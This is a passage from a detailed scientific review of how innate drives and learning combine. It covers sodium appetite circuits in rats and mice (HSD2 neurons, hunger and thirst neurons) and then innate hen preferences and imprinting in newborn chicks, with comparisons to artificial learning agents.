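In the same experiments, the sodium-trained rats pressed more when tested one day after training, but not eight days after. Stouffer and White's rats still preferred the salt compartment after two weeks on a low-sodium diet, so rats don't generally forget about salt that quickly. Whatever made the cage exciting may have worn off faster than the memory of which of two places had contained salt.

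### Wants that depend on felt pleasure

Dickinson and Balleine explain incentive learning through pleasure. When an animal consumes a substance, it feels how pleasant the substance is in its present need state and gives it a value for that state. It later uses this value when considering an action that would produce the substance. This is how the animal fills in r(s, m) in the planning formula for a new need m. Until it has consumed the substance in the new state, it uses the value it learned in an earlier one, which is why the rats that were no longer thirsty kept pressing. Dickinson and Balleine call this the "cognitive–motivational interface" in the title of their chapter in *Pleasures of the Brain*, because pleasure links what an animal knows about its actions to what its body needs.

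In this theory, the inherited part can be simple. The genome has to make salt taste good to a sodium-depleted rat, but it doesn't have to encode salt's value in the planner, because the planner would learn that from one mouthful eaten in the depleted state.

The evidence on taste agrees with this reasonably well. Lopez and colleagues cite Berridge's finding that hungry rats show more facial signs of pleasure at nutritious drinks, much as sodium-depleted rats do at salt. They knew of no direct evidence that thirst has such an effect, although most of their own experiments were about thirst.

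Illness provides a better test. Balleine and Dickinson made rats ill once after they had worked for sugar water, then tested their pressing. The rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar water again after the illness. This suggests that they had to experience it as disgusting before they stopped working for it, since if they had learned that sugar water leads to illness, one pairing should have been enough to put them off. In 1995 Balleine, Garner and Dickinson reported that ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug, weakened the effect of the illness on pressing, as the theory predicts if rats learn the new value by feeling sick. These results don't settle whether a rat feels anything in the sense that a person does, because a bodily reaction that it did not consciously feel could produce the same learning.

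The salt lever shows that the theory can't cover every kind of wanting. Robinson and Berridge's rats went to the lever before they had ever enjoyed the salt, and tasting it afterwards did not make the lever more attractive. Similarly, Balleine's rats performed the second action in the chain less as soon as they were full, and eating the pellets while full did not reduce it further. Together, the experiments suggest that an innate value can change how an animal responds to cues, and what it does just before a reward, without changing an action it has to choose for the sake of a later outcome. For salt, the evidence that such an action doesn't change comes mainly from Dickinson and Nicholas. If so, a salt-depleted rat choosing between two actions, only one of which had brought salt, should show no preference at first, but should prefer the salt action if it had tasted salt during an earlier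 shortage.

Whether a response changes at once can't depend only on how many seconds before the reward it comes. The salt lever appeared eight seconds before the salt, and the rats' response to it changed at once. In the 2005 experiment, rats were most likely to perform the second action within two seconds of the first, yet only the second changed at once. Byrnes attributes the difference to how far ahead different kinds of prediction reach, and he counts distraction and intermediate steps as part of that distance, along with time. The salt lever stayed in view until the salt arrived, but a rat that had finished the first action still had to turn to the second before it got the sugar.

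## The nerve cells that signal a lack of salt, food or water

The formulas so far represent the animal's need state with a single letter, m. In a living brain, particular cells have to detect the shortage and signal it to other cells that control behaviour. Neuroscientists have identified several of these cell types in mice, because they can now switch one type on or off and watch what the animal does. In optogenetics, they use a virus to make the cells sensitive to light and shine light on them through an optical fibre. In chemogenetics, they give the cells an artificial receptor and inject a drug that acts on it.

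### How a loss of sodium reaches the brain

The kidneys release renin when blood pressure drops or too little salt passes through them. Renin leads to the production of angiotensin II, which narrows the blood vessels and makes the adrenal glands release aldosterone. Angiotensin II and aldosterone both act on the brain.

Aldosterone acts through a receptor that many brain cells have. In most of these cells aldosterone has no effect, because stress hormones such as cortisol occupy the same receptor and circulate at 100 to 1,000 times the concentration. A few cells contain an enzyme, HSD2, that breaks down the stress hormones and leaves the receptor free for aldosterone. *HSD2 neurons and the neural circuitry underlying sodium appetite* (Jarvie, 2018) reports that the only cells in the mouse brain with both the receptor and the enzyme are in the nucleus of the solitary tract, a part of the brainstem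 that receives signals from the internal organs. Researchers call them HSD2 neurons. Mice whose brains lack the enzyme eat more salt, presumably because the stress hormones then act on these cells as aldosterone would.

A mouse has only about 240 HSD2 neurons. In *Aldosterone-induced salt appetite requires HSD2 neurons* (2024), Gasparini, Peltekian and colleagues reported that humans also have them in the same part of the brainstem, and estimated that three human brains contained 617, 1,003 and 1,252 of the cells. Pigs have them too, so they are probably an old feature of the mammalian brain. It is unclear whether they make people want salt. The closest thing to evidence is that, among patients who produce too much aldosterone, those with an aldosterone-secreting tumour eat the most sodium.

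*Aldosterone-Sensing Neurons in the NTS Exhibit State-Dependent Pacemaker Activity* (Resch, Fenselau and colleagues, 2017) showed that a lack of sodium makes HSD2 neurons fire spontaneously, much like the heart's pacemaker cells. They do so through ion channels best known from the heart. Resch said in the Neuroscience News article *Pass the Salt* that hormones appeared to influence HSD2 neurons more than other neurons did. If so, HSD2 neurons can respond to a first shortage without any learned input.

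*Aldosterone target neurons in the nucleus tractus solitarius drive sodium appetite* (2006) reported that HSD2 neurons became active along with salt appetite even without aldosterone. Rowland describes rats without adrenal glands that, after one day on a sodium-deficient diet, had at least as many active HSD2 neurons as intact rats had after a week without sodium. This helps explain why Richter's rats, which could make no aldosterone, still craved salt. Angiotensin II could activate HSD2 neurons in such animals, since the neurons have receptors for it and fire faster when experimenters stimulate those receptors.

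### Switching HSD2 neurons on and off

Jarvie's thesis includes an experiment that she and Richard Palmiter published in 2017. They gave the HSD2 neurons of mice a receptor that excites the cells when a particular drug activates it. After an injection of the drug, male mice drank more of a solution about as salty as seawater, which mice normally avoid, but no more water than usual. Females responded better to a weaker solution. The effect was gone by the next day.

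The appetite was fairly specific. Stimulation did not make the mice drink more of a sweet, sour or bitter solution, or of calcium chloride. It did make them drink more potassium chloride, but they preferred table salt when they had a choice. Ordinary mice that lack sodium also drink more potassium chloride, so the stimulation reproduced their natural appetite quite closely. The rats in Handal's experiment did not show this increase when they lacked sodium.

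Resch and colleagues found instead that, in mice with enough sodium, stimulating HSD2 neurons made the animals eat salt only if angiotensin II was acting at the same time. Diet may explain the disagreement. Jarvie and Palmiter kept their mice on low-sodium food so that nothing else would supply sodium during the tests, and this may have raised the animals' angiotensin II. But the mice also had salt solution to drink in the first tests, so it isn't clear that they were short of sodium. The length of the stimulation could matter too, since salt intake rose more when Gasparini and colleagues stimulated the cells continuously than after a single injection.

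Experiments that silence the cells also give conflicting results. Jarvie and Palmiter used a drug to inhibit HSD2 neurons in sodium-depleted mice, which then drank only slightly less salt solution. They concluded that other cells must contribute. But Resch and colleagues describe the neurons as necessary for sodium appetite. Jarvie and Palmiter also tried to block the cells' output permanently with tetanus toxin, but after about eight days the mice had lost at least a fifth of their body weight and had to be put down. The cells may do more than control salt intake, or the toxin may have harmed the mice in some other way.

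Gasparini and colleagues tested whether aldosterone needs HSD2 neurons to increase salt intake. They pumped the hormone into the fourth ventricle, a fluid-filled space next to the brainstem. Mice drank the most salt solution at 5 to 10 nanograms an hour, which raised the hormone in the fluid around the brain to about the level they had measured in mice on a low-sodium diet. The same dose in a ventricle further forward had no effect. The researchers then used a toxin to kill HSD2 neurons in other mice, and aldosterone did not make these mice drink salt solution, but one mouse that kept more than half of its HSD2 neurons drank as much as normal mice. Killing a larger group of neighbouring cells did not stop aldosterone from increasing salt intake.

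This shows that a few hundred cells are necessary for the appetite that aldosterone produces, but not whether they are necessary after a real loss of sodium, when angiotensin II also rises.

The hormone also took about a week to have its full effect, whereas direct stimulation of the cells worked fully on the first day. Gasparini and colleagues think that aldosterone gradually changes which genes are active in the cells. A slow effect would explain why rats in the metyrapone experiment developed a normal salt appetite although their aldosterone couldn't rise. Rowland and Morian tested those rats within a day of the sodium loss, perhaps too early for aldosterone to matter. A slow effect is harder to reconcile with the finding by Epstein's group that blocking aldosterone's receptors halved the salt intake of depleted rats.

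The appetite for sodium also depends on the amount of aldosterone, little of which gets from the blood into the brain. Gasparini and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 nanograms per decilitre of blood is more than enough to make the kidneys save sodium, but that the appetite requires well over 100. An animal in a mild shortage would then save the sodium it has, and look for more only when saving isn't enough. Most people eat so much salt that they may never reach the higher level.

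### From the brainstem to the salt

HSD2 neurons connect to a few places in the hindbrain and to one in the forebrain, the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (BNST). Resch and colleagues found that HSD2 neurons drive salt appetite through the BNST. Cells in the subfornical organ that respond to angiotensin II also act on the BNST, so the effects of aldosterone and angiotensin II could combine there. The subfornical organ is a part of the forebrain that hormones in the blood can reach easily. The route through the BNST also fits Stellar's report that salt appetite requires the forebrain.

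In Yuki Oka's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology, Lee, Augustine and colleagues (2019) studied one of the hindbrain targets, the pre-locus coeruleus. They reported in *Chemosensory modulation of neural circuits for sodium appetite* that a lack of sodium activates a group of cells there, while a lack of water doesn't. HSD2 neurons excite many of these cells directly, and after the experimenters killed HSD2 neurons, a lack of sodium activated far fewer of the pre-locus coeruleus cells.

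When Lee and colleagues stimulated the cells with light, mice with plenty of sodium licked strong salt solution and even rock salt, but only while the light was on. Inhibiting the cells reduced salt intake in sodium-depleted mice. Jarvie had earlier stimulated a broader group of cells in this region and the neighbouring parabrachial nucleus without producing any salt appetite, so the effect evidently depends on which cells are stimulated.

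Stimulating these cells is also unpleasant. Mice avoided the side of a box where the light came on, and pressed a lever when each press paused the light for 20 seconds. But the cells seem to make the taste of sodium attractive directly, as an inherited drive would require. The stimulated mice kept licking salt even though the light drove the cells whatever the mice did, so licking probably brought them little relief. That makes it hard to explain their licking by supposing they had learned that salt ends the unpleasant state.

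In naturally salt-depleted mice, one second of licking salt quickly reduced the cells' activity, and the effect lasted several minutes. Water, potassium chloride and an empty bottle had no such effect, and neither did salt when amiloride blocked its taste. When Lee and colleagues put salt solution directly into the stomach through a tube, the cells stayed active and the mice then drank as much salt as they would have without it. An infusion reduced their appetite for salt only after two hours, by about 41%. Water in the stomachs of thirsty mice and glucose in the stomachs of hungry ones took effect much sooner.

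Part of the signal that quietens the cells comes from inhibitory neurons in the BNST, which become active when a depleted mouse tastes sodium. The inherited link between sodium and its taste therefore makes the animal accept salt and later helps it stop. But the animal can't stop as abruptly as the recordings suggest, because Rowland's depleted rats kept drinking concentrated salt solution for an hour or more. Either the quietened cells stay partly active after the first taste, or other cells keep the animal drinking.

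### Seeking salt and tolerating its taste

Strong salt solution stimulates the taste cells for bitter and sour as well as those for sodium. A salt-depleted animal could drink it because the sodium taste has become more attractive, the bitter and sour tastes bother it less, or both. Yameng Zhang's thesis from Oka's laboratory, *Neural Circuits Underlying Salt-Taste Valence* (2026), shows that different nerve cells produce the two changes. The thesis includes work published in 2023.

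Sodium-depleted mice drank weak salt solution even when it contained bitter quinine or unpleasant minerals such as potassium chloride. Thirsty mice drank the salt solution on its own but refused the mixtures. Stimulating cells in the pre-locus coeruleus made mice want sodium but no more willing to tolerate other tastes. These mice also drank the salt solution but refused the mixtures, and they preferred weak salt to strong.

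To find the cells responsible for tolerance, Zhang and colleagues compared gene activity in about 10,000 neurons from the subfornical organs of normal and sodium-depleted mice. Depletion had activated only one type, which has a receptor called Ptger3. Stimulating these cells did not make mice start drinking, but it made thirsty mice drink much more of a salty or bitter solution. With the cells inhibited, sodium-depleted mice refused weak salt solution if it contained quinine or potassium chloride.

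The tolerance extended to bitter tastes and, less strongly, to sour ones, but not to heat, pain, the burning of capsaicin or a taste that the mice had learned to avoid. Stricker and Wilson's sodium-deprived rats did drink a salt solution they had learned to avoid, so something other than these cells must have overcome their aversion. The cells for seeking and the cells for tolerance apparently work independently, because killing either group left the other just as responsive to sodium depletion. Responses in the nerves from the tongue hardly changed, so the adjustment probably takes place in the brain.

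These results bear on a puzzle from the lever experiment, namely why depleted animals like extremely salty solutions but still prefer moderate ones. One answer was that the need for sodium adds value to every salty taste while a penalty for excessive strength stays the same. The new findings suggest that the penalty also shrinks. To see the difference, suppose that a normal animal values the taste of sodium at +0.2 and that an extreme solution carries a penalty of 1.2. Let the seeking cells add 1.5 to the value of sodium, and let the tolerance cells cut the penalty to 0.3. These numbers are only an illustration:

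| Active cells | Moderate solution | Extreme solution |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| Seeking cells only | +1.7 | +0.5 |
| Tolerance cells only | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Both groups | +1.7 | +1.4 |

With only the seeking cells active, the animal accepts both solutions but clearly prefers the moderate one, as Yameng Zhang's stimulated mice did. A smaller penalty could also explain why Robinson and Berridge's depleted rats gaped less than half as much at the 9% solution. If the same is true of rats, a need for sodium changes the value of salt through at least two factors, not a single one like κ, and only one of them is specific to sodium.

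### Hunger and thirst as teaching signals

The best-studied need-sensing cells are the AgRP neurons of the hypothalamus, which become active when an animal is short of energy. Stimulating them makes a well-fed mouse eat voraciously. In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, Betley and colleagues (2015) found that mice avoided having these neurons stimulated and came to prefer flavours and places they had experienced while the neurons were inhibited. In other experiments, mice learned to avoid whatever they experienced while their thirst neurons were activated.

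Betley and colleagues concluded that animals learn from the fall in these cells' activity when they meet a need. In the temporal-difference rule, the reward r would be the activity before an event minus the activity after it. If eating in a certain corner of the cage lowers the activity from 1 to 0.2, r is 0.8 and the corner gains value. The genome would have to specify only the cells and what changes their activity, and the animal could learn the rest. This seems a plausible account of how a young animal learns where to find food and water. It doesn't explain a rat's first approach to a salt lever, because salt has not yet lowered the activity of the rat's sodium-sensing cells.

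In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) recorded from AgRP neurons in awake mice and found that, surprisingly, merely detecting food reversed the effect of hunger on them. The sight or smell of food, or a learned cue that food is coming, silences the neurons within seconds, often before the mouse has taken a bite.

No genome can specify that a particular sound or light means food. If such a cue silences AgRP neurons in hungry mice, a learned prediction must be reaching cells that are wired to sense the state of the body. This is the clearest evidence so far that the two kinds of circuit connect. But explaining the lever experiment requires an influence in the opposite direction, because in Robinson and Berridge's rats a need changed the response to a learned cue. Every mouse has also been hungry and eaten before, so it has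 had many chances to learn which cues come before relief.

Another puzzle is how AgRP neurons can drive eating when they fall silent just as the meal begins. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, published by Chen, Lin and colleagues in 2016, suggests that the hunger signal outlasts the activity of the cells that produce it. The experimenters used light to stimulate AgRP neurons in well-fed mice for an hour with no food present, then switched off the light and provided food. The mice ate almost as much as they would have after a night without food. This happened on each mouse's first trial, so the mice had not learned it during the experiment. One minute of stimulation had some effect, and waiting half an hour before providing food reduced the effect only modestly.

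*Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* suggests that the silence of AgRP neurons could make the animal stop searching so that it can start eating. Or it may give the brain quick feedback about a meal, since the hormones that signal fullness rise slowly. The silence may also help with learning. Reed, Reichenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice*, found that briefly inhibiting these neurons helped mice learn about a particular place.

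Chen and colleagues disagree with Betley and colleagues about what drives eating. After an hour of stimulation of their AgRP neurons, mice pressed a lever for food about 223 times, compared with 28 times for a lever that did nothing. The stimulation had ended by then, so the mice weren't pressing to escape its effects. Chen and colleagues concluded that AgRP activity makes food more rewarding and is itself rewarding. The second conclusion contradicts Betley's results, but the first is compatible with them, because an unpleasant state could still make food more rewarding.

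Thirst neurons seem to affect behaviour differently from hunger neurons. Stimulating them for an hour before water was available had no effect on how much mice drank later. Mice licked about 508 times while the light was stimulating these neurons, compared with about 3 times for unstimulated mice. This fits the idea that thirsty animals drink to escape an unpleasant state, which is what *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* concludes. Salt appetite resembles thirst in that Lee's mice also had to be stimulated while the salt was there.

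### Dopamine and cues for salt

The salt circuit has several routes to the dopamine cells of the ventral tegmental area. According to *Sodium Homeostasis, a Balance Necessary for Life*, a 2023 review, both the BNST and the pre-locus coeruleus send fibres there. Through these fibres, a lack of sodium could change how dopamine cells respond to salt, a change seen in recordings from rats tasting it.

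However, salt appetite doesn't seem to depend on those cells. Jarvie's thesis cites experiments in which damage to the ventral tegmental area left the appetite intact. Blocking dopamine receptors in the lateral hypothalamus strongly reduced salt intake, while blocking them in the nucleus accumbens did not change the appetite. If dopamine contributes to salt appetite, it more likely acts in the hypothalamus.

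Looking for salt and drinking it also depend on different brain regions. When experimenters inhibited the ventral pallidum in sodium-deprived rats, the rats no longer looked for salt where they had learned to expect it from their surroundings. They still drank salt solution when they had it. The circuit from HSD2 neurons to salt intake may therefore be enough for an animal with salt in its mouth, while an animal that has only a cue also needs the ventral pallidum. This agrees with Tindell's recordings from the ventral pallidum.

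None of these studies traces the connection between the cells that sense the need for salt and the learned response to a salt cue. Lee and colleagues recorded from the pre-locus coeruleus while mice licked, but did not show them a cue they had learned to associate with salt before ever running short of it. Tindell recorded responses to such a cue, but from the ventral pallidum, not the need-sensing cells. It remains unknown whether a learned prediction of salt reaches the need-sensing cells, as predictions of food do, or whether the need signal travels to the ventral pallidum and changes the response to the cue there.

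Recording from the pre-locus coeruleus during the lever experiment could help to show where the need for salt and the prediction of it meet. If the lever evokes something like the taste of salt in the circuit, as in the Pavlovian explanation that Dayan and Berridge consider, the cells should become quieter when the lever appears, before any salt arrives. If the need and the prediction meet only downstream of these cells, the cells should remain active until the rat tastes salt. Lee's depleted mice provide weak evidence for the second possibility, since licking an empty bottle didn't quieten their cells, but they may not have expected any salt from it.

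## Newly hatched chicks and the shape of a hen

A genome can single out sodium by its taste, but a hen is harder to specify. She looks different from the front and from the side, and no cell in the eye responds only to hens. Yet chicks that have never seen anything already have visual preferences, including one for things shaped roughly like a hen. This preference influences which object a chick approaches in its first days, and therefore which one it learns to follow. Unlike sodium appetite, it doesn't correct a shortage in the body.

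### Imprinting

Chicks and ducklings can walk soon after hatching, and at first they approach almost any conspicuous object. After some time with one object, they stay close to it and avoid others. If that object disappears, they become restless and call shrilly. This form of learning is imprinting, which Bolhuis (1991) defines in *Mechanisms of avian imprinting* as a narrowing of the young animal's social behaviour to one object or class of objects.

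In nature the object is usually the mother or a sibling, but in the laboratory it can be a rotating red box lit from inside. Researchers hatch chicks in the dark, show them the box for an hour or two, and later let each chick choose between the box and something new. The chick often stands in a running wheel, so it can run towards an object without reaching it. Its preference score is the percentage of its running towards the familiar object, and 50 means no preference.

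McCabe (2026) reports in *Filial Imprinting* that chicks that spent 15 minutes with a red box or a blue cylinder preferred that object for at least two days. Chicks that spent an hour with the object had about the same preference score, but their preference weakened less when they saw the other object the next day.

Chicks imprint on an object without getting food or warmth from it. Seeing the object may itself be rewarding, since chicks will learn to do something that brings a conspicuous object into view. If so, the genome supplies the reward, r, and the chick learns in detail what the rewarding object looks like.

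### A preference that develops in the dark

In the 1980s Mark Johnson, Johan Bolhuis and Gabriel Horn tested whether a chick's preferences come entirely from what it has seen. They hatched chicks in the dark. When the chicks were a day old, some saw a rotating stuffed jungle fowl (the domestic chicken's wild relative), some saw a rotating red box and some saw only white light. The chicks chose between the fowl and the box either 2 or 24 hours later. In all three groups, the preference for the fowl was stronger at 24 hours than at 2.

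Training shifted the scores by an amount that stayed about the same over time. With all scores expressed as a preference for the fowl, the result is a simple sum:

score(t) = B(t) + k

B(t) is the score of chicks that saw only light, and k is the effect of training. B rises between the two tests. As an invented example, suppose it rises from 50 to 65 and training with the box makes k −30. Box-trained chicks would then score 20 at the first test and 35 at the second. They would still prefer the box, but less than before, even though they had not seen a hen between the tests.

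The preference for the fowl also appeared in chicks that had seen nothing, if they had spent two one-hour sessions in a running wheel in the dark. Chicks left undisturbed in the incubator did not develop it. The wheel sessions had this effect only between about 20 and 40 hours after hatching.

To find out what the chicks were responding to, Johnson and Horn next offered them an intact fowl and increasingly damaged versions of one. Chicks preferred the intact fowl only when the alternative had no recognisable parts left, as with a box covered in small pieces of pelt. They showed no preference between a whole fowl and a head and neck on their own, or between a fowl and a stuffed duck or polecat. Johnson and Horn concluded that the head and neck attracted the chicks.

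That conclusion rests mostly on chicks failing to choose, which could also happen if they couldn't tell the objects apart or didn't care. In *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks*, Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara (2019) therefore covered the heads of some stuffed animals and other body parts of similar ones. Before the test, the chicks heard rhythmic music in the dark, which brings out the preference as the wheel does.

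| Choice offered | Chicks that preferred the first | Mean score for the first | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuffed hen or scrambled hen | 10 of 12 | 63 | 0.015 |
| Stuffed chick or scrambled chick | 8 of 10 | 60 | 0.034 |
| Duck with wings covered or duck with head covered | 10 of 11 | 66 | 0.008 |
| Polecat with trunk covered or polecat with head covered | 7 of 14 | 50 | 0.95 |

The ducks provide the direct evidence about heads, because the two models differed in little besides the head. The polecat result is harder to interpret, because the chicks may have been afraid of a predator's face, or a polecat's head may simply not attract them. Johnson and Horn's chicks had treated the polecat and the hen alike, but nobody had tested whether they liked the polecat for its head. According to *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, later work narrowed the attractive feature down to the natural arrangement of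 the eyes and mouth.

These preferences are modest, since a score of 63 means that the chicks did more than a third of their running towards a box of feathers. They can also be brief. *Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli* compared three breeds. Taken together, the chicks favoured the stuffed hen in their first five minutes of sight, and the breeds differed only later in the test.

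### Thirteen points of light

Chicks also innately prefer a certain kind of movement. To separate movement from shape, Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato filmed a walking hen and replaced her with 13 dots of light at her main joints (*Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, 2005). People who see such a film recognise a walking animal at once. The researchers also made three other 13-dot films. In one, a frozen frame of the hen rotated like a solid object. In another, the dots moved at random. In the third, the "scrambled hen", each dot moved exactly as it had in the walking hen but started one centimetre away from its original position, so people no longer saw a hen.

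The experiment used 765 chicks that had hatched in the dark, about 95 for each pair of films. Each chick spent half an hour on a treadmill in the dark and then six minutes in a runway with a screen at each end. The chicks stayed longer near the walking hen than near the rotating or random dots. They also preferred the scrambled hen to both sets of dots, and showed no preference between it and the walking hen. A walking cat attracted them as much as a walking hen.

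Vallortigara and colleagues think the chicks were attracted to semi-rigid motion, in which some points, such as two on the same limb, stay a fixed distance apart while other distances change. But shifting the dots in different directions would have disturbed many of those fixed distances, and the chicks liked the scrambled hen anyway. The chicks may have been responding to the paths of single dots. According to *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation*, the dots on the feet can be enough to suggest a walking animal to people.

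Researchers have since found several more of these preferences. Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, found that new chicks approach things that are red and large. Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024), in *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, showed chicks pairs of hens made of moving dots, and found that females, but not males, prefer a pair facing each other to a pair standing back to back. So the chick may have a collection of crude detectors rather than a single template of a hen. Queen Mary University of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* describes a 2026 model in which newborn animals combine many weak, short-lived biases to make better choices. For example, if nine independent biases each picked out the mother 60% of the time, a majority of them would do so 73% of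 the time.

### Damage that removes the learning

If the innate preference and imprinting are separate processes, researchers should be able to destroy one and leave the other intact. A small region of the chick's forebrain, the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM), makes more RNA the more a chick learns during imprinting. Chicks that lose this region on both sides before training don't imprint. If they lose it shortly after training, they no longer recognise the object they were trained on, whereas damage to two other forebrain areas has no such effect.

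In 1984 Horn and McCabe reviewed several of these experiments and noticed that the damage eliminated preferences for boxes and cylinders, but only partly eliminated a preference for the stuffed fowl. Johnson and Horn explained this two years later, when they found that chicks without the IMM still developed the innate preference for the fowl. In 1987 they gave chicks a harder task, exposing each to one of two stuffed jungle fowl. Intact chicks later preferred the one they had seen, but chicks without the IMM didn't, which means they are still attracted to hens but can't learn to recognize their own.

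The damage also left some reward learning intact. Chicks without the IMM could learn an action that let them see the imprinting object. Bolhuis reports that Johnson and Horn attributed the impairment to a loss of recognition memory. The sight of the object could still reward a chick that could not remember having seen it.

Evidence from drugs makes it less likely that the innate preference survives moderate damage merely because it is more robust than imprinting. The nerve poison DSP4 impairs imprinting at a dose that leaves the innate preference unchanged. Testosterone raised the preference scores of chicks trained with the fowl but not those of chicks trained with the box, which suggests that it strengthens the innate preference and not the learning. The innate preference may depend partly on the nucleus taeniae, a region comparable to part of the mammalian amygdala. *Research evidence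 from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress* (2020) cites an experiment in which this region responded to hens but not to scrambled versions of them.

### From a rough template to one hen

The two-process theory combines these findings. It proposes that an innate detector draws the chick towards things that have a head or move like an animal, and a separate learning system memorises whatever the chick then spends time with. John Morton and Mark Johnson later proposed the same division for human babies, who look at face-like patterns from birth. They called the detector Conspec and the learning system Conlern.

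The detector can be crude because a new chick mostly has to tell its mother from the straw, stones and shadows in a nest, and rarely from a duck or a cat. Once the chick is close to her, it has to learn that the views it sees from different angles and in different lights belong to one animal. Seeing these views in quick succession seems to help. When experimenters alternated two views of a model hen quickly, chicks were later slower to learn to tell the views apart than chicks that had seen them alternate slowly. Views that follow each other closely evidently become part of the same memory, and in a nest such views nearly always come from the same hen.

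The chick's preference for novelty also changes as it learns. After a short time with an object, chicks prefer something slightly different from it. They firmly prefer the familiar object only after longer exposure. Patrick Bateson, who modelled this change, suggested that the early interest in small differences leads a chick to learn more of an object's features. With a hen, the chick would look at sides of her it hasn't seen yet. After four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed fowl, chicks can distinguish it from another with similar plumage, using far more detail about that hen than the detector could provide.

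The detector does not limit what the chick can memorise. Bolhuis and colleagues waited until chicks had developed the preference for the fowl, then trained them with the red box, and the chicks still learned what the box looked like. The innate preference thus works mainly by changing where the chick goes and what it looks at, so the genome need not contain a description of the mother.

### Imprinting on the wrong object

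The method fails when the most attractive object nearby isn't a parent. When the zoologist Konrad Lorenz hatched geese in an incubator, they followed him. *Attraction to Motion* (2005) specifies that they followed his boots. The goslings' learning worked, but they had learned to follow the wrong thing. Some species are less prone to this error. Lorenz couldn't get newly hatched curlews to follow a human keeper, and he supposed that they inherit a more detailed picture of a suitable companion.

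Imprinted preferences can change, although Lorenz believed that imprinting could not be undone. In the 1960s Salzen and Meyer raised chicks with a coloured ball for three days, then replaced it with a ball of another colour for three more, and the chicks switched their preference to the second ball. But traces of the first attachment can remain. In some later experiments, chicks went back to their first object after spending time with both.

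The innate preference makes some mistakes easier to correct than others. Boakes and Panter kept chicks for two days with either a live hen or a moving toy windmill, then gave them a moving cup. The windmill group became attached to the cup, but the hen group did not. Bolhuis and Trooster got a similar result with the stuffed fowl and the red box. A day with the fowl changed the preference of chicks that had imprinted on the box, while a day with the box hardly affected chicks that had imprinted on the fowl. The detector therefore keeps drawing a misled chick towards hens, but it can help only if the chick can see one. It may not help if the wrong object also has a head. Chicks raised first with one live hen switched to a second hen after three days with her.

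### What the word "innate" leaves out

In 1953 the psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked Lorenz's division of behaviour into innate and learned. One of his main examples was pecking, which looked innate because chicks do it soon after hatching. Zing-Yang Kuo had watched chick embryos through openings in their shells and seen the parts of the movement appear one by one. The embryo's head lies on its chest, and from about the third day the beating heart moves the head up and down. A day or so later the head bends when touched. The beak begins to open and close as the head nods, and after about eight days fluid entering the throat makes the embryo swallow. By the time it hatches, the chick has been nodding, opening its beak and swallowing for over a week.

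Kuo's observations don't prove that pecking depends on these earlier movements, but Lehrman's argument doesn't require that proof. Raising an animal in isolation deprives it of certain experiences, and shows only that the behaviour can develop without those experiences. Lehrman argued that people who call the behaviour innate are naming the question of how it develops and then no longer investigating it.

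Bolhuis, who helped discover the preference for hens, considers it misleading to divide the causes of development into innate and experiential ones. The preference illustrates his point well, because it does not appear in chicks that nobody disturbs. Ducklings provide an even better example. Gilbert Gottlieb found that their preference for the calls of their own species depends on sounds they hear before hatching. What ducklings find attractive also depends on their company. *Maternal and peer imprinting in mallard ducklings* reports that, in conditions resembling a nest, ducklings preferred stuffed ducklings to a stuffed hen, and suggests that they imprint on their mother's looks only after they leave the nest and follow her.

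Still, running in a wheel in a dark room gives a chick no information about where a hen's eyes are. Exercise, handling and music all bring out the same preference, so they probably trigger or permit its development without determining what the chick prefers. The preference is innate in the same sense as the rats' appetite for salt, because the chick doesn't need to have seen a head to develop it. Lehrman's question about how the brain develops a circuit for heads remains unanswered.

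### Artificial agents raised like chicks

Justin Wood's group at Indiana University raises another challenge by asking how much of a chick's visual ability a general learning system could acquire from the chick's own experience. The group raises chicks alone in chambers where the only objects are images on two screens. For the first week, each chick sees one object rocking through 60 degrees. In the second week, it chooses between that object, often shown from new angles, and an unfamiliar one.

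In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) built virtual copies of the chambers and raised 312 artificial agents in them. Each agent had a simple neural network for vision and could move and turn. Its only reward was an internal one for encountering something new. All the chicks imprinted, spending on average 88% of the test near their object when the other screen was blank. Only 37% of the agents imprinted, and their average was 59%. In the harder test with new angles, 87% of the chicks recognised their object, compared with 5% of the agents. Another 21% of the agents went to the wrong object because its image looked more like what they had seen in training.

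Networks do much better when they only have to process images and don't have to control their own movement. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, trained networks on 10,000 images from each version of the virtual chamber. The networks learned to recognise the object from new angles, and those that learned from the order of the images succeeded and failed on much the same angles as the chicks. This is good evidence that a week with one object can teach a general learner a great deal. A week also gives a chick many chances to learn. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) cites an estimate that visual systems learn from a new prediction every tenth of a second, which would come to 432,000 predictions in 12 waking hours. However, the experimenters moved the camera for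 these networks and used labelled images to train a classifier that read out which object the network was seeing, whereas a chick has to move its own eyes and decide which object to stay with.

The agents in the earlier experiment also started with preferences, since their designers had built in a reward for novelty, but they had no initial preference for any particular sight. International Congress of Infant Studies' *Solving the origins of knowledge* argues from such models that imprinting and social preferences can develop without innate social knowledge. That may well be right for imprinting on an artificial object. But chicks prefer a hen's head before they have seen anything, so a fair test would show a hen and a scrambled hen to agents with no visual experience. Some might favour the hen by accident, but it would be surprising if nearly all did, as the chicks do, because even agents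 with the same learning rule and the same chamber turned out very different from one another.

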